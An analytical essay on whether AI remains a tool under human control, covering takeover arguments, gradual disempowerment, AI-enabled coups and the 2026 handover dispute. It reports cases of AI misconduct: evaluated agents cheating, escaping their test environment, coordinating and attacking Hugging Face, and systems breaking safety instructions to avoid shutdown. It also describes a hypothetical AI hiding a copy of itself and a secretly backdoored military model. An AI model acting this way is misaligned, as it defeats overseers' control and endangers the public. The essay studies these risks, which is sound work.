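Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be what he calls Tool AI, provided that people's control over it keeps up with its abilities. For example, a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that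 combine all three properties, and shield those who build more limited ones.

Aguirre's scheme allows more useful products than a ban on AI taking actions would, but the three properties aren't equally hard to add. A company needs enormous resources to train an intelligent, general model. A customer can then make it much more autonomous in an afternoon by giving it a scaffold and turning off the requests for approval. A law that applied only once a system had all three properties would often take effect too late. This is probably the best argument for Aguirre's caps on computing power, which apply to the developer before any customer is involved.

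### OpenAI's aim and its proposed limits

OpenAI sells agents but says that people should stay in charge. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that AI should help people achieve their own goals. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) compares AI with steam engines and electricity, which also made people more capable. He and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a separate note that automating everything "is not the future we want", as TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reports.

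In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected to an earlier OpenAI statement because it assumed AI could remain a "mere tool" indefinitely. He argued that people will give an AI a goal if it has none, make it an agent if it isn't one, and take the human out of the loop as soon as the human no longer contributes anything. He thought this would happen even if every AI did exactly what its user intended, because anyone who kept a person in the loop would lose to competitors who didn't.

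OpenAI could reply that it never promised to build only tools in Karnofsky's sense, and that an agent can work under human direction, as a sheepdog does. But Mowshowitz's main objection is about whether people will keep directing AI once doing so costs them money. OpenAI had not explained in its published principles what would make them continue.

On 30 November 2026, during a public dispute over handing decisions to AI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly answered him. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they asked AI companies to agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that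 they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

They proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. It is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it measures the wrong thing for this purpose. OpenAI's own scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a perplexity limit could have missed most of the progress that turned chatbots into working agents. Perplexity also doesn't reflect what a model is allowed to do, so an adviser and an unattended agent with the same pretraining would get much the same score. They also suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters but much harder to measure.

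Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They did say that the limits have to be shared, because without common rules a cautious company falls behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Branwen had made much the same argument ten years earlier to explain why tools would lose.

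## What control means and how an AI system could take it

Altman and Brockman wrote that humanity should keep control over its future, which could mean a lot of control or very little. A company could say it is in control because it reads and understands every plan its agents make, or just because it has an off switch, even if it doesn't know when to use it.

Human control over an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop it. People have this control if a different decision by them would change what the system does, soon enough for the decision to matter. Getting the outcome they want isn't enough. A passenger who wants to go to Leeds doesn't control the train that takes her there, because it would go to Leeds whatever she wanted.

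People can easily miss the moment when they lose control of an AI system. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments because the data look unreliable. The screen confirms the order. But another agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps sending changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them. The operator has lost control of the shipments without knowing it, whether or not the agent meant to defy anyone.

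Laws often require "human oversight", which can be less than control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) treats control as acting before or during an operation, and oversight as setting policy or reviewing what happened. An auditor who finds out in March that an AI agent deleted records in January has exercised oversight, but too late to prevent the deletion.

### How demanding the definition should be

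In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person among the system's designers and users to understand what it can do and to know that they may have to answer for its behavior. A system can meet both conditions without anyone operating it directly.

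A landmine fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the reasons for not killing a farmer, even if the soldier who laid it knew exactly what it could do. The AI that planned the electricity grid could have the opposite problem if it responded to everything the engineers cared about but none of them understood its plans well enough to answer for them.

Aguirre asked for more in *Control Inversion* (2025). He listed five things that people must be able to do:

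- understand what the system is doing and why;
- change its goals;
- set limits that it keeps to;
- override its particular decisions;
- shut it down in an emergency.

He doubted that people could do these things with a superintelligence, partly because of its speed. He compared its owner to a chief executive who lives much more slowly than the staff. If the staff worked fifty times as fast as their boss, they would do fifty days of work between one morning's instructions and the next.

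The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, set a simpler test in its September 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". This definition does not mention reasons, understanding or blame.

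These accounts lead to different conclusions about the OpenAI agents that carried out the attack. The agents didn't respond to OpenAI's reasons for leaving other companies alone, so the tracking condition failed. On Aguirre's list, the limits failed but the shutdown eventually worked. The panel's definition is harder to apply, because OpenAI's staff had a warning in June and chose to let the evaluation run. Someone could argue that they still had control and neglected to use it. But the definition includes the word "reliably", and people can't rely on an off switch if they don't recognize when to use it, so the staff probably had lost control in the panel's sense.

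Tracing is the most useful idea for deciding who should be held responsible for an accident. The panel's definition is better for judging whether people could lose power to AI, because it depends only on what people can still do.

However, it takes people's wishes for granted. A system that could change what people ask for would look perfectly obedient. In the forum thread *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one participant suggests that control would mean nothing unless the AI treated the human skull as a black box that it must not influence. Another thinks that an AI could simply leave people's ultimate goals alone. The worry about influence is a good one, so any definition of control must also require that people reach their decisions without the system steering them.

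### Losing control and being controlled

A machine controls people only if it determines what they can do and they can't take that power back. A machine can be out of control without controlling anybody, as when a lorry's brakes fail.

People routinely let machines overrule them. In normal flight, the computers of an Airbus A320 won't let the pilot stall the aircraft, however hard the pilot pulls on the stick. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) discusses the idea of having AI control people in policing, war and disaster relief, where people often decide under stress and with little information. As long as people can end such an arrangement, they haven't lost power to the machine. In a takeover, by contrast, an AI system, or several together, gains decisive power over people against their will.

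In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) explains that an AI that sought power would be unusual among technological dangers because it would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it isn't trying to spread. The damage from a melted reactor or a crashed plane is also passive. With a power-seeking AI, a containment plan that worked at first might later fail because the system had learned about it.

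Nothing like that has happened on a large scale. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that AI becoming so capable that people can't control it "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". Stuart Russell wouldn't disagree about takeover, but he says people have already lost control of some systems. Hindustan Times quotes him asking about the future, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

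### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to set out the takeover argument in steps that people could dispute one at a time. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some work that brings power, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

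He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 … | Probability, given the premises above | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
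| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

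In full, the calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Both figures are now history. He published them before ChatGPT existed, and years before companies sold agents that could work for hours without supervision.

The arithmetic still helps show where people disagree. Carlsmith was least sure whether safe systems would be much harder to build and whether power-seeking would grow into a takeover. If both probabilities were 60 per cent instead of 40, the total would be about 12 per cent. Multiplying six guesses also tends to give too low a total if the person guessing is slightly too cautious at each step. Carlsmith discusses such problems in an appendix.

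Companies now sell agents, and customers let them act with less and less approval, which is good evidence for the premise about incentives. The serious objections are to the later premises, which depend on an idea about goals.

### Why power would help with almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, including resources and their own survival. Bostrom developed this into what he called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is a step toward another goal, such as earning money to buy a house. His list of such goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. His famous example, which Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* retells, is a machine that tries to make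 as many paper clips as possible and begins to use up all the metal on Earth.

Suppose an AI has ten years to find as many large prime numbers as it can, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that its owners will switch it off. Its chance of running for the full ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If it could reduce the yearly risk to 1 per cent, by hiding a copy of itself or by persuading its owners that they needed it, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent. It could also find more primes if it had more computers.

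The percentages would be the same if the AI's goal were to cure diseases or write as many sonnets as possible, rather than to find prime numbers. The AI doesn't have to hate people or fear death to have a reason to avoid being switched off, because being switched off would mean fewer primes.

The example assumes that the AI has a goal that lasts for years and that it can never finish, and that it puts primes ahead of its owners' permission. A coding agent that has an hour to make one test pass gains very little from surviving until next year. If its developers have trained it to let people switch it off, it also has a reason not to hide a copy of itself.

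### Whether developers could train it away

Carlsmith's third premise is that this kind of training will be much harder than building a system that merely looks safe enough to sell. The economist Daron Acemoglu is less alarmed. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he writes that he knows of no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames the recent incidents on laboratories that optimize their models for narrow measures, such as user approval and benchmark scores, and so teach them to cheat and flatter. He would prefer carefully measured systems for particular fields.

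Acemoglu is probably right about what went wrong, but the condition after his "if" is the hardest part to meet. Developers have to reward something they can measure, so a model trained to behave well could learn to do so only where its behaviour is scored. OpenAI's Pachocki, who has more access to such models than almost anyone, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Outlook Business.

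The UN panel gives another reason to doubt that progress alone will solve the problem. Its report, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. A system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more competent. But if a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's, greater competence can make matters worse, because the system gets better at achieving that goal.

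Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training shapes what a model does but leaves what it ends up wanting largely to chance. They mainly compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. This produced people who like sweetness and who went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would not have predicted these sweeteners.

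The comparison shows that a training process can produce wants that don't match its target, but not that it must. Developers can examine a model, test it and train it again, and no one did this during human evolution. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the argument that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to steer much of how they build AI.

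Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can safely test the situation that matters most. Developers can check how a model behaves when it has no chance of overpowering them, but not how it behaves when it has a real one. The first real test may therefore come when a model first gets that chance, and people might not survive a bad result. This is a strong argument for great caution, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty expressed in the title of their book.

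### Whether real systems would seek power

Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that seeking power helps achieve most goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about systems that always choose the best available action. In a simplified case, a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes has a random value drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the system stays on for three-quarters of possible goals. With 99 outcomes to choose from later, it would stay on for 99 per cent of possible goals.

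The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this kind don't justify the fears people base on them. "Power" in Turner's theorems means roughly having many valuable outcomes within reach. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids being shut in a cupboard gains power in this sense without taking any from people. To get from these theorems to Carlsmith's fourth premise, someone would have to show that real systems would pursue power over people far enough to cause enormous damage.

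Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, examined Bostrom's list using decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses. He imagined agents with randomly chosen desires and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more options later. He didn't find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

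Thorstad and Gallow are right about the theorems, because developers don't pick goals at random and training doesn't produce a system that always finds the best course of action. Turner himself has warned against applying his results directly to trained models. But the theorems were only part of the case, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on what developers reward. Companies want agents that finish long, difficult jobs, so they reward persistence and finding ways round obstacles. An agent can learn those habits even if the theorems about random goals don't apply to it.

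Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found good evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power in the real world. The UN panel has since reported a closer case, in which OpenAI's agents tried to cheat in an evaluation and, to do so, pursued intermediate goals such as getting out of their test environment and onto the internet. The panel's earlier findings, reported in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, include laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

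The agents took internet access because it was useful for passing the exam, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But their behavior did not show that they sought access for any other purpose, and models have shown few stable aims across situations. The case for the fourth premise is stronger than when Hadshar wrote, but it still depends on what happens as companies give agents longer tasks and more lasting goals.

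### Whether they would succeed

An AI system could seek power and fail to get it, because even a system that is brilliant at strategy needs the means to carry out its plans. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power bears most directly on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking would grow until humanity was helpless.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI on the internet can earn or steal money, pay people to do physical work, and persuade or blackmail others. In a fictional story in their book, an AI called Sable gets this kind of help before the public knows there is a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a real superintelligence would win, any more than a weak chess player knows how a strong program will win.

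Chess makes this look easier than it would be, because both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. An AI that wanted to build a weapon or run a power station would need information it couldn't get by thinking, and would have to wait for experiments, deliveries and people. Carlsmith also notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them, which weakens arguments from intelligence alone.

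But organizations can remove the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. *Are we losing control of AI?* in The Straits Times quotes Amodei as saying that a misaligned swarm of agents could potentially take over the internet within six to 12 months if capabilities keep accelerating without enough safeguards. This is only a forecast, and Amodei runs an AI company, but it concerns the kind of access that agents already have.

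Many people picture a single machine taking over. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one, since he counts the power that many systems gain in total. This raises the question of whether they would act together. Drexler has argued that people could make collusion difficult by using diverse systems with different information and tasks and having some check the work of others. Suppose ten systems could each expose a plot, and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is

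1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent. If they are ten copies of one model and all behave alike, the chance is still only 20 per cent.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the pessimistic case. OpenAI had put its agents in separate test environments and expected them to work alone. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes how the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared discoveries. These agents all faced the same kind of evaluation at the same company, so they had unusually good reasons to cooperate. It is less clear that rival companies' systems would cooperate, particularly if one could gain by reporting another.

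Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect rivalry between AI systems to protect people. Superintelligent systems with different goals could still bargain with one another and leave humans out, because humans would have little to offer. That seems plausible if every system is misaligned and far more capable than people. If some still work for their owners, Drexler's checks are much more likely to work. It would then be wise not to use one company's models both to run important systems and to guard them.

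Carlsmith's last premise, that such a loss of power would be a catastrophe, is the least disputed. He doesn't assume that humans should always hold power, and he allows that they might choose to share it with AI, but he is concerned with a loss that AI systems impose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think such a loss would plausibly lead to human extinction. AI systems might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building competing AI systems, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

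### What the international report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control is.

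In their February report, Bengio and his colleagues used "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. That definition is much stricter than the UN panel's. OpenAI's agents escaped reliable control for a time in July, but the company could still shut them down. The attack can therefore count as a loss of control under the panel's definition without contradicting the February report.

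Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said in September that the three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel still gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

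## How people could lose control without a takeover

The UN panel was worried about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. People could also lose power while every system does what its operator asks. Institutions might stop needing most people, a small group might use obedient machines to rule everyone else, or people might decide that AI should make the important decisions. People debating whether AI is a tool or a controller tend to overlook these possibilities, because none of them requires a machine to seize power.

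### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on AI. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work and so can't neglect them too badly. This need is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

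Their example is a cup of coffee, which almost anyone in a rich country can buy because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it. The customer can pay because she does work that somebody else wants. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output.

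Suppose this customer is a bookkeeper for a chain of coffee shops, and an AI system becomes able to do the accounts. The owner might like to keep her, but a rival that has replaced its bookkeepers can sell coffee for less. Soon AI also orders the beans, sets the prices and picks sites for new shops, and a manager who insists on reviewing each decision slows the chain down. Young people stop training as bookkeepers, so after a few years hardly anyone could take the work back. As other people lose their wages too, the shops lose customers. Coffee may even become more expensive, if companies that run data centres can pay more than farmers for land and electricity.

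The bookkeeper also loses influence over the government. Dean Ball heads an OpenAI team that studies the future of institutions, but he writes for himself in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). He points out that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them and taxpayers to fund them. He thinks states may soon be able to use force without soldiers, automate their offices and fund themselves from the output of data centres. People could then lose their power even if they kept voting.

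A made-up country shows how much could change. It produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, so its revenue is

0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 18 + 8 = 26

and 69 per cent of that comes from wages. After AI has taken over most of the work, the country produces 300 units, but workers get only 15:

0.30 × 15 + 0.20 × 285 = 4.5 + 57 = 61.5

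Wages now provide 7 per cent of the revenue, so the government would lose little if workers refused to pay tax. It is also much richer. It could replace everything workers have lost, keep up its old spending and still have 4 units left. The bookkeeper might live as well as before, but only while the government chose to pay her, and she would have little except her vote to make it do so.

In what Kulveit and his colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, but their choices direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

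Cultures have also depended on people's work, so they have had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive. That limit would disappear if machines did the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point. Suppose the bookkeeper now spends her days talking to an AI companion that a company has tuned to hold her attention. If half a town had withdrawn from ordinary life like this in 2020, its employers would have had a strong reason to object. They would no longer have that reason if they didn't need the town's workers.

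Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people could not count on noticing this loss of control and voting to stop it, because the economy, the state and culture would no longer correct one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and persuasion, win friendlier laws and grow richer still. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough; the coffee chain's AI, for example, did what the chain wanted throughout.

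Harari has a related fear that in five, ten or twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that finance, politics and science could become impossible for people to understand. People who don't understand a system would struggle even to know what to vote for.

### Whether people would let it happen

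In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would slide towards disaster without resistance. He criticizes such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects movements for and against AI, serious conflict, and countries taking different paths. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

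Americans are already resisting parts of the AI boom. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57 per cent opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14 per cent said they would be comfortable with one nearby. Kulveit and his colleagues expect resistance to fail. I think Jedlička is right that they make the decline look too smooth, particularly in its early years, when people still have the most leverage. A bookkeepers' strike, for example, could work this year but be useless in ten years. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and the conflicts he predicts could themselves do great damage.

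Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the theory. They do little paid work, yet governments in most rich democracies treat them well, partly because they vote. So laws and habits can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those workers. Nobody knows how long votes would protect people if the economy needed almost no one's work.

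Oil states are probably the closest real test, since a government funded by oil needs little tax from its citizens. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens generous benefits but very little say in government. Norway was already an established democracy when it found its first big oil field in 1969, and it still is one. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic in general, but Norway's example suggests people can keep their say if they secure it before the government stops depending on their taxes. Even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers and police, though, so oil tests only part of the theory.

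Another objection is that people own the data centres. If AI systems obey their owners, the power that the bookkeeper loses goes to those owners, not to machines. Kulveit and his colleagues reply that competition would force owners to delegate too, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. That is plausible for a coffee chain with many rivals, but an owner without serious rivals could keep making the decisions and might then have more power than any king.

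### A few people with obedient AI

Even dictators have needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. By most accounts, commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. If the hardliners had been able to send machines that obeyed whoever controlled them, the assault would have gone ahead.

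In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the research group that published the report, lists three dangers:

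- A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model that otherwise behaves normally.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

Suppose an engineer secretly trains a model to obey him whenever he uses a certain phrase. The company sells the model to the army, which tests it for months and finds nothing wrong, because nobody on the test team knows the phrase. Inspectors can't detect this loyalty by examining the model's weights either. By the time the engineer uses the phrase, the model might control thousands of drones.

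In such a coup, AI could be a tool in all four senses that fit a hammer, and most people would still have no say in how they lived. Even if AI is only a tool, then, people are not necessarily safe from others using it to rule them.

A perfectly obedient AI is the tool that someone plotting a coup needs. A military model would be safer if it refused to fire on the country's parliament, but a model that overrules its user is less of a tool. Someone also has to decide which orders the model will refuse, which gives considerable power to the company that trains it.

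Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one. Ball also wants to stop any small group from dominating everyone else, but he warns that if anyone can use the most powerful systems, one malicious person could easily harm thousands. Giving access to courts, legislatures and rival companies, but not to everyone, would still provide much of the protection against domination by a small group.

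No present system could do everything Davidson and his colleagues describe, and armies still need soldiers. But their argument is easier to accept than the one about takeover in one respect, because it depends on people wanting power, as many always have, and not on what AI systems will want. It also assumes that the systems reliably obey, which the attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt. A plotter who gave weapons to a system he couldn't check might put the system in power instead of himself.

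Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also fears people who use AI to hurt others more than he fears AI itself, partly because he thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. That is little more than a hope, since a system can understand people well without caring about them. He adds that people could fight back with other AI systems of similar power. This argument is more convincing, unless the same few people control those systems too.

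### The dispute of November 2026

People could also deliberately give AI systems authority over important decisions, which is known in this debate as a handover. AI companies began quarreling publicly over the idea in late 2026.

On 22 October, Ball gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the "silent consensus". OpenAI published a version as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own. He asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and run its factories. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If this happens everywhere, people will no longer direct the economy, and they may also lose political power. Ball thinks many people in the AI industry expect this future but rarely say so aloud.

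According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, Ball argued that people should stay in charge because they built civilization, an attitude he called "human chauvinism". The student magazine agreed with his conclusion but complained that he never explained what was valuable about human rule. That criticism is fair, because having built something doesn't by itself give anyone the right to run it forever.

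Other executives soon made similar statements. At a New York Times conference in November, Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times reports that he also said offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

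Three days later, Mills (2026) connected these remarks with Anthropic in an Axios article, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. She reported that executives were pushing back against a view, common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees had come to agree that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should. She also cited an old product slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

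Mills also quoted several of Amodei's remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

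Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing governance to AI was a terrible idea. He accused Axios of confusing this with letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating such tasks would save many lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop it where it threatened too many jobs or let AI build its own successors too freely.

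He also dismissed his rivals' claim that AI is "just a tool" as a slogan. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him on this. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

The published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic plans to let AI govern. The slide is several years old, and outsiders can't check what unnamed people said about private conversations. Amodei's February remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving, though he didn't discuss the remark in his reply. Both accounts could also be true, since some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. An employee who expects a handover may also dread it. Ball told Axios that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but added, "People don't always think it's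 good. Some people do."

Altman and Amodei reject the same thing in nearly the same words. They disagree mainly about whose products and plans are consistent with that rejection. The proposal for shared limits that OpenAI's leaders made on 30 November had at least some substance.

### The argument for handover

Nobody in the dispute publicly defended a handover of society, but there is a serious argument for one:

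1. AI makes some decisions with fewer fatal mistakes than people do.
2. If people keep those decisions, some of them will die who would otherwise have lived.
3. Keeping a decision in human hands is not worth those lives.
4. So people should hand over any decision that AI makes better.
5. AI will eventually make political decisions better too.
6. So people should eventually let AI govern.

According to Mills, people who favour handing over decisions point to self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars halved that number, each year of delay would mean about 20,000 more deaths. Waymo reported in 2025 that over about 57 million miles, its driverless taxis had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. This was the company's own research, and it covered too few miles to show much about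 deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.3 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would probably have had fewer than one in that distance.

Still, the first two premises are plausible for driving. So is the third, because a bad driver endangers other people too. If the results hold up, people should let the cars drive themselves.

But they would be handing over much less than it seems. Although the cars make the decisions on each trip, the passenger still chooses where to go, the city still sets the speed limit, and regulators can take the cars off the road. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, another driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country.

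The argument breaks down at the fifth premise. People can compare the two kinds of driver by counting crashes because nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better, but they disagree about whether a government should spend more on pensions or on schools. An AI might predict the effects of each budget better than any minister, but it can't choose the better one without some view of how much pensioners and children should each get. Researchers can also learn from millions of car trips, while wars are too rare to provide that much evidence about whether an AI is good at conducting them.

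Some public decisions are more like driving. An AI might send ambulances to the right places faster than a person could, and there is a strong case for letting it, as long as people set the aim, check the results and can take the job back. That case would justify handing over many separate tasks, but not the authority to set their aims.

### The argument from legitimacy

Amodei's case against government by AI is an old argument against dictators. Put in steps, it runs:

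1. People who have to live under a government should be able to choose it and remove it.
2. This is true even if another government would decide better.
3. People could not remove an AI that governed them.
4. So they should not let one govern, however good its decisions are.

He doubts that autocracies make better decisions, but says that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". In practice, democracies are less strict than this. Voters can't dismiss the head of a central bank, and many countries chose this arrangement because they thought independent banks would control inflation better. This is acceptable because an elected parliament gave the bank its powers and can change them.

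The third premise therefore isn't always true. If a parliament let an AI set interest rates and could easily take the power back, the argument wouldn't apply, but it does apply to a handover that nobody can reverse. Even a unanimous vote wouldn't make such a handover legitimate, because the handover would also bind people not yet born.

Defenders of the second premise should admit that if an AI government would prevent a famine that an elected one would cause, people would die because the elected one stayed in power. I still think the premise is right, mainly because a government that nobody can remove may later make a mistake that nobody can correct. This reason is about safety as much as rights, so it should also matter to people who only want to save lives.

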